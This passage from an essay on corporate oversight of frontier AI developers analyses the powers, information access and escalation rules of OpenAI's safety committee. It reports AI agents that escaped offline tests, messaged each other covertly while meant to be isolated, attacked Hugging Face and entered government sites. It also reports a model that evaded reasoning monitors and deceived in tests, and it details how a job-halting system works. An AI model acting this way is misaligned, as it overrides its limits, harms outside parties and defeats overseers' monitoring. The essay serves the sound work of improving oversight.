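OpenAI's written policies also differ in how much they cover. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones. The older Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment and, according to Not For Private Gain, calls for halting further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. But California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer, narrower policy, so the legal penalties are strongest at release, when a committee is already most likely to be watching.

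Training is harder for a committee to supervise than a release. A release has a date and a file of test results, whereas researchers start, stop and restart training jobs all the time. A committee can sensibly review the start of a very large run or its resumption after an accident, but it can't review what happens in between.

### What the 2025 agreements give the SSC

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains two descriptions of the SSC's power that don't quite match. In one, OpenAI's nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security, in line with the "current practice" from before the restructuring. In the other, the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds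 would permit the release. Executives therefore cannot defeat an objection just by pointing to a test the model passed.

An approval right suggests that a model must wait until the committee approves it, while a power to require measures suggests that the model can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. The word "effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the SSC has something amounting to an approval right without a formal vote. The memorandum does not describe the "current practice" it relies on.

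The unpublished contract presumably settles the matter. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of it and any material amendment. OpenAI also hasn't published the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that first set out the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked for the resolution and for the contract's wording on what counts as safety and security.

It is also debatable whether the SSC can stop a training run. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", and development normally includes training. But the memorandum mentions halting only a release, and "up to and including" could make that the most drastic measure available. The broader reading seems better, because the approval right covers the PBC's actions "relating to safety and security" in general, which surely include restarting a run in which a model has just escaped its test environment. The question should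 still be settled before an emergency.

The undefined phrase "safety and security" also limits what the SSC can approve or refuse. If executives decide what the phrase covers, they decide which questions the committee considers. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A list of actions that always need the SSC's approval would be more useful than a definition. The contract that sets out the SSC's powers could include such a list, covering at least the largest training runs and the first internal use of a new class of model, and let the SSC's chair add to it.

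### Two formal delays

The best evidence of how the SSC has used its power is Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

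The informal delays are more revealing than the formal ones. A request for data can hold up a release only if the release is waiting for the committee, so in practice the SSC seems to have had something close to the power to approve releases in advance, at least for the models it reviewed.

The quoted testimony includes no dates, models or reasons for the delays, or how long they lasted. A delay could have been two days to finish reading or two months to repair a dangerous fault. We also don't know how many models the committee let through. Two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest a more demanding committee than two in a hundred. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the SSC, or that it has never asked them for anything expensive. Kolter testified before the summer of 2026, when the harder decisions came.

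OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a yearly table. For each model the SSC reviewed, the table would give the date the committee received the safety evidence, the length of any delay and what the company changed as a result. If OpenAI waited six months to publish the table, competitors would learn little from it.

### The halts of 2026

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

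OpenAI gave more details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28. OpenAI presented all of these steps as the company's decisions and did not mention its boards or the SSC. It had said that the SSC would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, so the committee had some part in that summer's events. But it is not publicly known whether the committee approved the pause or the restart.

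By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the critical threshold. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI nonetheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework contained no safeguards for a critical model, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that threshold. Whoever approved Astra therefore had no standard written in advance to judge it against.

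OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with mixed safety results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra followed safety restrictions better than its predecessor, but was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. If the SSC's approval right works as Kolter's testimony suggests, the committee must have reviewed this release. The overview does not mention the SSC, so outsiders cannot tell whether it approved the release, asked for changes or stayed silent.

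On September 20, an AI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system again. The pause lasted until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's report in which the company again describes the decisions as its own, without saying who inside it made them.

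OpenAI was still in that pause when it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on September 28 that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that OpenAI had scrapped a release planned for October after poor results on alignment tests, including more deception than in earlier models. OpenAI would still build later versions on the same base model. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". All the public evidence suggests that management made the decision, but outsiders couldn't tell if the SSC had privately requested it.

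In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy, so the directors presumably agreed. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei is chief executive and a director, so the announcement alone does not show whether the board voted on the delay or whether anyone consulted the trustees.

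Management announced every one of these halts, and there is no public evidence that an oversight body ordered any of them. The executives deserve credit for stopping, but their decisions are little evidence of the overseers' power, which matters most when executives want to go ahead. OpenAI's executives had their own reasons to stop that autumn. The company's agents had entered government websites without authorization, and industry leaders were due to meet President Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. Executives who pause voluntarily can also resume when they like, unless someone else has to approve the restart.

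### Should any private body hold this power?

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A developer has a strong financial interest in selling the best model, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. A careful company also cannot force its competitors to be careful. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead in setting enforceable rules.

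This objection still partly applies to the SSC. Its members must ignore profit when they make safety decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI chose them, and most also sit on the board of the company that would lose money from a delay.

But taking the power away from the SSC would, for now, leave it with the chief executive rather than a regulator. In August 2026, the US government was still developing a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

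A regulator would also do a different job. It could decide whether a finished model may go on sale, much as it does with cars, a comparison made by Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London. Following thousands of research jobs, where the trouble of July and September began, would be much harder for it. Somebody inside the company has to be able to stop those jobs, and somebody other than the executives should have a say in when they resume.

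The state also has some oversight of the SSC. The foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and the two sides can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. But the attorney general's office is not an AI regulator. The memorandum lets it charge OpenAI's nonprofit for outside experts when it reviews a transaction such as a change of control, but has no such provision for checking the SSC's judgment of a model.

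Anthropic's February policy offered a different argument, that if one developer pauses alone while others carry on without strong safeguards, the world may end up less safe. This argument has some force against a long halt by the most careful company, but much less against a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra on September 3.

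Jackson's objection is a good reason to put a public authority above these committees, but it does little to justify weakening them before that authority exists.

### Thirty-five seconds and a committee meeting

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job directly. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily in a cache,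 which takes time to update. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request.

Before a job can be stopped, a person must decide to stop it or a monitor must trigger the stop, and that can take much longer than the stop itself. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call then have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the job if they can't. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour after detection even if everybody followed the rules.

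On September 20, monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI has since extended Control Room to all its frontier research jobs, but not to its public services, for which it says it has separate emergency procedures. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done on other people's computers.

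No committee can work at this speed. Suppose the SSC, whose five members all have other jobs, could get a quorum onto a call in four hours. That would be quick for a board committee, but about 400 times as long as Control Room needs. If engineers had to wait for the call before stopping a job, the SSC's power would make the company less safe.

Overseers should therefore delegate any halt that is urgent and cheap to reverse. Stopping one job by mistake wastes some computing time, while letting the wrong one run for four hours may let a model into another company's network. Release and restart are different. A few days' wait seldom does much harm, and a mistake may be impossible to take back. One workable division would be:

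| Decision | Who decides | If the SSC stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a single job | Software or the staff on call | The job stays stopped |
| Pause all frontier training for up to 72 hours | The head of safety or the SSC's chair, each acting alone | The pause ends after 72 hours |
| Begin a new largest training run | Management, subject to the SSC's veto within seven days | The run begins |
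| Resume work after a severe incident | The SSC, by approval in advance | The pause continues |
| Release a model more capable than any before it | The SSC, by approval in advance | The release waits |

A delay like Anthropic's in November is one of the slow decisions. Six weeks is plenty of time for a board to meet, ask what the company will do with the delay and decide what it should achieve before pretraining begins.

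The SSC also has to know that the delegated halts work. The automatic shutdown failed on September 20, so a longer list of reserved powers would not have helped. The committee should be able to order unannounced drills, in which a harmless job simulates a breakout and an outside engineer times how long it takes to stop. It should receive the results unedited by management.

Restarts need the most care. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but did not say who those people would be. If the SSC had to approve every restart, engineers would hesitate to stop a job, knowing they would then wait a week for five busy directors. The committee's approval should therefore be necessary only after the most severe incidents, and the engineers on call should know in advance which those are.

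## Information: what executives know and directors can demand to see

A committee that must decide whether to approve a restart after an accident first has to find out what went wrong, but it gets most of its information from the people whose work it is judging. Executives know more than their overseers, a gap economists call information asymmetry. It takes three forms.

A right to demand documents works well when executives withhold a fact, but poorly when they bury it, on purpose or not, in more material than a part-time director can read. It also works poorly when executives don't know the fact themselves, which can happen because AI models are hard to evaluate. A model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and an engineer who notices something odd may not see what it means.

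The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was mostly a case of OpenAI's management not knowing what its AI agents were doing. According to a timeline assembled by Not For Private Gain, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised message board by May 12. A team at the company noticed but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation the agents were taking and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

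OpenAI's executives could not have told the SSC what they had not worked out. But some of their staff knew of warning signs, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about any of them before July. Sending the committee everything would not have helped much, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers have little reason to inform a board that can overrule them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, working paper 2005, final version 2007) offers a reason to share information. Boards advise chief executives as well as supervising them, and the advice is better when directors know more.

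In their model, a company has to choose one project out of many. The chief executive learns something about the company that bears on the choice, often when the board does not, and decides whether to share it. The directors then gather their own information and choose how hard to monitor, which sets the probability that they take over the decision. If they do, they pick the project, and the chief executive loses both the preferred project and the standing that comes with being in charge. If they don't, they offer advice and the chief executive decides.

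When a chief executive shares information, the board can give better advice but is also more inclined to step in. Adams and Ferreira assume that independent directors find monitoring less burdensome than directors whose careers depend on the chief executive, so independent boards monitor harder. Once a board is independent enough, the chief executive stops sharing information. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board that is told more, even though it pushes back less.

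Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose advice is worth 3 to a chief executive and being overruled costs 10. Suppose also that the board never overrules an executive who stays silent, and overrules one who speaks with probability p. Speaking pays if

3 − 10p > 0

so the executive shares only when the chance of being overruled is below 30%. In Adams and Ferreira's own setup, directors advise only when they have not taken over. The condition is then 3(1 − p) > 10p, and the threshold drops to about 23%.

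A real board may also overrule an executive who stays silent. If it does so with probability q, the executive weighs 3 against 10(p − q), the expected loss from the extra risk of speaking. If q is 20%, the executive in the simple version of the example shares the information as long as p is below 50%. A board that rejects every proposal it does not understand has a q of 100%, so its executives can only gain by explaining themselves. This is another argument for requiring advance approval of a few decisions, such as the release of an unusually capable model.

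The result depends on several assumptions: the chief executive dislikes losing control, wants the directors' advice, is their main source of facts and cannot be forced to talk. The value of that advice is doubtful at a frontier AI developer, because former executives and officials may have a lot to offer on a stock market listing or a dispute with the government but much less on whether a test for deception is any good. If their technical advice is worth 1 rather than 3, the threshold falls from 30% to 10%. Management would then probably be open with its board about money and politics and guarded about the AI models. Executives may want the technical opinion of a director like Paul Christiano, and could tell him more for that reason alone.

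Compulsory disclosure lets shareholders have a board that is both tough and well informed, because executives have to hand over the facts either way. Adams and Ferreira explain in a footnote that they left this possibility out because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. A silent chief executive may also have nothing to report, so a board that punishes silence will sometimes punish honest ignorance. Such ignorance is common in AI development, so compulsion works best for information that certainly exists, such as the results of a named test or the record of a safety review.

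Another remedy is to separate advisers from supervisors, as two-tier boards do in several European countries. Executives can then confide in advisers who have no power to overrule them. OpenAI has two boards, but nearly the same people sit on both, so it gets little of this benefit. Anthropic's trustees also combine the roles by advising management and choosing most of the directors who supervise it.

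### How much outside directors learn in practice

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) finds that outside directors improve a company's performance when information about the company is easy to get, and worsen it when that information is hard to get. Earlier research had struggled to show any effect, partly because a company in trouble may add outside directors, which makes the directors look like the cause of the trouble. The study avoided this problem by using American rules, introduced from 2002 onward, that forced some companies to appoint more outside directors regardless of performance.

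Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) studied 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. They judged how hard it was to get information about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how wrong the analysts' earnings forecasts were and how much the analysts disagreed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outside directors lowered the return on assets by 2.2 percentage points where information was hard to get and raised it by 1.6 points where information was easy to get. Across all companies, the effects roughly canceled out. These figures come from a rough draft and may differ from the published ones.

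A frontier developer is surely one of the companies where outsiders find it hard to get information, at least about safety. But the study measures profits and market value, and a safety committee that delays a release may reduce both while doing its job properly. Analysts' forecasts are also a poor measure of how hard it is to learn whether a model deceives its users. The study supports the narrower worry that adding independent directors without giving them a good source of information can make decisions worse.

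Part-time directors can still learn a good deal. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), Ravina and Sapienza measured directors' knowledge by how well they traded their own companies' shares, since people who know more should buy at better moments. They used reports that insiders had to file with the American securities regulator from 1986 to 2003. Executives' purchases beat the market by 12.10% over 180 trading days. Purchases by independent directors of the same companies did 2.12 percentage points worse, but still beat the market by about 10%. The gap was widest at companies with weak shareholder rights and disappeared at the best-governed ones.

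Independent directors also beat the market when they sold shares shortly before bad news, so they were hearing bad news as well as good. But a director can sense that the shares are underpriced, or that trouble is coming, without being able to say what is wrong. Ravina and Sapienza could study only the directors who traded, about half of a typical company's independent directors in any year. Their study also does not measure what directors know about safety. Nobody could repeat it on Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares, or on OpenAI's directors, because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange.

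Ravina and Sapienza found that when independent directors traded their own company's stock, audit committee members earned returns 1.89 percentage points higher than the others. This may be because audit committee members deal directly with the auditors, which gives them a regular source of information besides the chief executive. Companies may also put their most financially skilled directors on that committee. An AI company's safety committee likewise needs a regular source of information besides the chief executive.

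Directors' behavior in the boardroom is harder to study because companies keep their minutes secret. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. NBER's summary of the working paper lists only nine companies, with a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

Management presented the directors with a single option on 99% of the issues they discussed. The directors disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues, asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings the board did at least one of these three things or voted against the chief executive's position, so the directors were paying attention, even though they rarely chose what to focus on.

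Minutes can't show what management left off the agenda, or whether the directors asked the right questions. Disagreements may be rare because the proposals were good, because the chief executive dropped anything contentious beforehand, or because the directors gave in. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite interviews in which directors elsewhere describe similar behavior to argue that the boards they studied resemble others. But none of the eleven companies had a committee that could stop a product on safety grounds. The SSC has caused delays by asking for data, which suggests that it is more inquisitive than those boards.

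Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that boards had forced out at least two of the four chief executives who left during the study, though no public record showed it. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that the SSC does nothing.

An oversight body could change the 99% figure by requiring management to present at least two options for every major release, such as releasing now and releasing after specified further tests, with the evidence for each. Executives would still write the options, but they would have to reveal what they had considered and rejected.

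### The disputed disclosures to OpenAI's old board

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 complained mainly that facts had been withheld from them. They have since publicly described three such facts, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

The best-documented case of a board not being informed is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, says the directors discovered it on social media. She testified that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported. Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children,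 so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director, gave similar accounts.

Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed strongly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They disputed the importance of the launch, but not how the directors learned of it. Their argument has some merit, because few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become a sensation, and a promise to tell the board about "major" launches might not have covered it.

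Another complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had given up control of it that spring. OpenAI described his ownership as temporary and said he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if he had none, the directors needed to know who legally controlled a fund bearing the company's name, because they had to judge conflicts of interest for themselves.

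The most serious complaint, about safety reviews, is also the least settled. Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. At the trial, the dispute was mainly about GPT-4 Turbo, the model Ilya Sutskever had mentioned in his memo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, who said a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer's answer assumed that Molo's facts were true, so it is not evidence for them. Mira Murati's testimony supports part of Molo's account, but Sutskever did not know whether the review had happened.

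McCauley told the court that, as a result, the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence" that they were getting what they needed to make informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Taylor's testimony that Altman had been "forthright" doesn't contradict hers, because it concerns the later board.

A safety review leaves a record, and OpenAI's directors in 2023 probably had the right to see it. If so, any one of them could have found out in an afternoon whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through a safety review by asking for the record.

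### What the law lets a director inspect

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the state's Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection.

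Stockholders have a weaker right to see company records. The burden is on them to show a proper purpose, and since the legislature amended the law in 2025 they generally get only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers.

It is less clear whether a director of a parent organization can inspect a subsidiary's records. The statute expressly lets stockholders inspect them if the parent holds them or could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary, but the provision on directors has no such language. The Foundation could argue that it has the necessary control because it can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group PBC. The PBC could respond that it has its own board and many other stockholders.

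For most of the Foundation's directors this hardly matters, because they also sit on the PBC's board and can inspect its records as PBC directors. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so they have neither a vote on the PBC's board nor a director's right to inspect the PBC's records. As a result, the two overseers with no duty to consider the PBC's profits have the weakest legal claim to see its records. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence to its contract with the SSC that gives every committee member the same right to inspect as a PBC director.

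The 2025 agreement with California's attorney general partly fills the gap for the SSC's chair, Kolter. He can observe the PBC's board meetings, as Christiano can, and has access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). An observer hears what the PBC's directors hear and can notice if executives give the SSC a different version. But if management has not told the PBC's board about a failed test, an observer won't learn of it there.

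At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit on the board of the company that builds the models, so section 220(d) gives them a direct right to its records. The trustees are not directors, so unless Anthropic has granted them more by contract, they would have to rely on the trust's position as a stockholder, which would get them board papers but probably not test results. They could instead ask one of the directors they chose to look. Directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so Anthropic would need to agree in advance that the director may share the findings.

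### Staff, evaluation logs and unreleased models

A lawsuit over records takes weeks even when the court expedites it, while a release decision may take days. A director who sues the company can also expect little voluntary help afterward. The statute covers books and records, but it does not clearly require an engineer to answer questions or entitle a director to try an unreleased model.

An oversight body therefore needs access rights in a contract. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group PBC to supply the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost, under a Support and Services Agreement that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on this point and has asked what access the SSC has to OpenAI's technology.

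One remark at the trial suggests that the Foundation may not be asking for much information. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research and may not have had the SSC in mind. But he chairs both boards, and if he sees the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, he has little reason to press for evaluation logs.

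Three kinds of access would do most to reduce the SSC's dependence on executives.

| Access to | What directors could learn | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at any level, without their managers present | Doubts that a summary left out | Employees may fear for their jobs |
| Evaluation logs | Whether a test ran, what the model did and which monitors were on | The logs are too long for directors to read alone |
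| Unreleased models | Behavior that nobody thought to report | Each extra user is a security risk |

Private conversations with staff might have changed the events of November 2023. The directors did not check the memo's claims with other staff, partly because they feared Altman would find out. If they had already been meeting engineers privately every month, a few more conversations would not have alerted anyone. The contract should forbid managers to ask employees what they told a director.

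Giving directors access to logs and unreleased models creates security risks. Directors often have other employers, travel frequently and may read board papers on their own laptops, which makes them attractive targets for anyone trying to steal a model. The company could reduce the risk by letting them read the logs and use the models only on its premises and equipment. Directors would also need skilled help, because one who chats with a model for an hour is unlikely to find a fault that a team of testers missed.

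Executives could fairly object that people write less candidly when they expect a director to read their messages. An engineer who would have typed "this result worries me" might say it to a colleague in person instead. This objection hardly applies to logs that software writes automatically, so a sensible contract would give directors routine access to the logs but require them to state a reason before reading anyone's messages.

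Another drawback, which follows from Adams and Ferreira's model, is that executives who feel the board is investigating them may stop volunteering information they don't have to hand over. That would be a bad trade if the directors gave up frank conversation for documents they couldn't interpret. The trade looks better for a safety committee, because executives may not have valued its technical advice highly anyway.

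Requests also take up staff time, and five directors writing separately to a team in the middle of an incident would do harm. The SSC could send all its requests through one person. Management would answer routine ones within a week and urgent ones within a day, and would put any refusal in writing to the whole committee. A written refusal is useful because the directors learn from it that the document exists.

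### Knowing what to ask for

Suppose the SSC had held all these rights on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI's staff decided that the suspicious evaluation could continue. A member would have had to ask whether agents in separate tests were leaving one another messages to uncover the problem directly. Very few directors would have thought to ask that, and OpenAI's own team had seen agents doing it without understanding what it meant.

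Broader questions are more likely to work. The committee could ask every month which tests ran without the usual monitoring, and which alerts staff had closed without stopping the job. Both questions would have been useful that June. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", and the list of closed alerts would have included the advice to let the test continue.

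A director would still have had to pick that entry out of a long list and doubt a judgment that the engineers on site had found reasonable. These two questions are also easy to write only because the accident has already happened, and the warning signs of the next one may be in a log that no director has any reason to open.

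## Escalation: what must reach the board unasked

Directors cannot ask for a log they don't know exists, so some news has to reach them without a request. Escalation means that someone inside the company passes a matter to a higher level because a rule requires it, whereas with an access right a director has to ask first.

An escalation rule needs five parts:

- a trigger, meaning the event that sets the rule in motion
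- a named sender, so that nobody can assume a colleague has already passed the news on
- a recipient
- a deadline
- a bypass, meaning a route around any manager who has a reason to hold the matter back

For example, if an AI agent gets onto the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, the head of security might have to tell the SSC's chair within 24 hours. Any engineer who knew about it could write to the chair directly.

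The trigger is the hardest part of an escalation rule to write. A rule about "serious safety incidents" works only if staff recognize that an incident is serious, and they may not understand it well enough or may prefer not to see it that way. Triggers should therefore describe events that staff can observe and leave the board to judge how much they matter. For example, a junior engineer can check whether a test that was meant to run offline reached the internet.

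### The duty of oversight in Delaware

In American corporate law, the duty to have a reporting system comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen thought their case was weak and approved a settlement that gave them very little. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need in time to act.

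Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In either case, they must have known that they were failing in their duty. The court treated a breach as disloyalty. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

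Few plaintiffs had any success with the theory until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products after listeria in them killed three people. A stockholder used company records to reconstruct what the directors had known. Tests had found listeria in Blue Bell's plants before the outbreak, and managers knew of the results. The directors heard some good news about food safety, but the minutes contained no sign that anyone had told them about the listeria. No committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the directors set aside no regular time to discuss it.

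Blue Bell answered that it had followed the food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The lower court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court revived it. Chief Justice Leo Strine reasoned that regulatory compliance and general briefings did not show that the directors themselves had tried to stay informed about food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. On this reasoning, a board lacks a reporting system if managers alone decide which warnings reach it.

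*In re Boeing* (2021) applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to the stockholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors. Management decided when to tell the board about safety. The directors first formally discussed the first crash almost four weeks after it happened, on an optional call, and treated it largely as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the case to continue on the claims that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning about the plane.

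Neither case reached trial. The judges assumed that the stockholders' allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a breach. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with relevant safety or engineering experience and to create an ombudsperson so that some of its staff could raise concerns without going through their managers.

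Most suits of this kind still fail. Allen himself called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on. Stockholders have to show bad faith, usually with little evidence beyond board minutes, and almost any genuine effort by the board is a defense. In a 2022 case about SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had compromised, directors had left cybersecurity to committees that told the full board little. The Court of Chancery thought the reporting was poor but dismissed the suit, because a poor system is not evidence of bad faith. It also doubted that the duty extends to business risks when the company has broken no law. Few laws yet specify how an AI developer must contain a model, so a suit over containment would be even harder to win.

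OpenAI's directors would probably pass the *Caremark* test because the SSC exists, reviews models and has delayed some of them. But a board can pass the test with a system that misses important warnings. The Foundation has no stockholders, so it would mainly be up to an attorney general to bring a claim about the SSC itself. Anthropic is more vulnerable to a claim because it has stockholders who could sue, and its board had no designated risk committee when SaferAI examined the company's safety framework in 2025.

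In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs in their own area to the people above them. A head of safety who keeps a grave warning from the board may therefore be personally liable, but, as with directors, only if they acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

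OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 contains enough dates to test what an escalation rule could have done. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, so the last column shows how long before July 11 each event happened.

| Date | What happened | A trigger that would have sent it to the SSC | Time before the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent left the first message asking other agents for help | Agents that should be isolated communicate | 60 days |
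| Around May 26 | A team saw the messages and forbidden internet access | An agent gets online from a job meant to be offline | About 46 days |
| June 27 | Staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required | Staff let a test continue after a containment alert | 14 days |
| July 4–5 | A server crashed, and staff found it compromised | An agent gains control of a company system | 6 days |
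| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed | Work restarts after a security incident | 4 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent | Another company reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent | None |

The 60 days in the first row are theoretical, because OpenAI has not indicated that any person noticed the messages on May 12. An escalation rule works only if a person or monitoring software detects the problem first.

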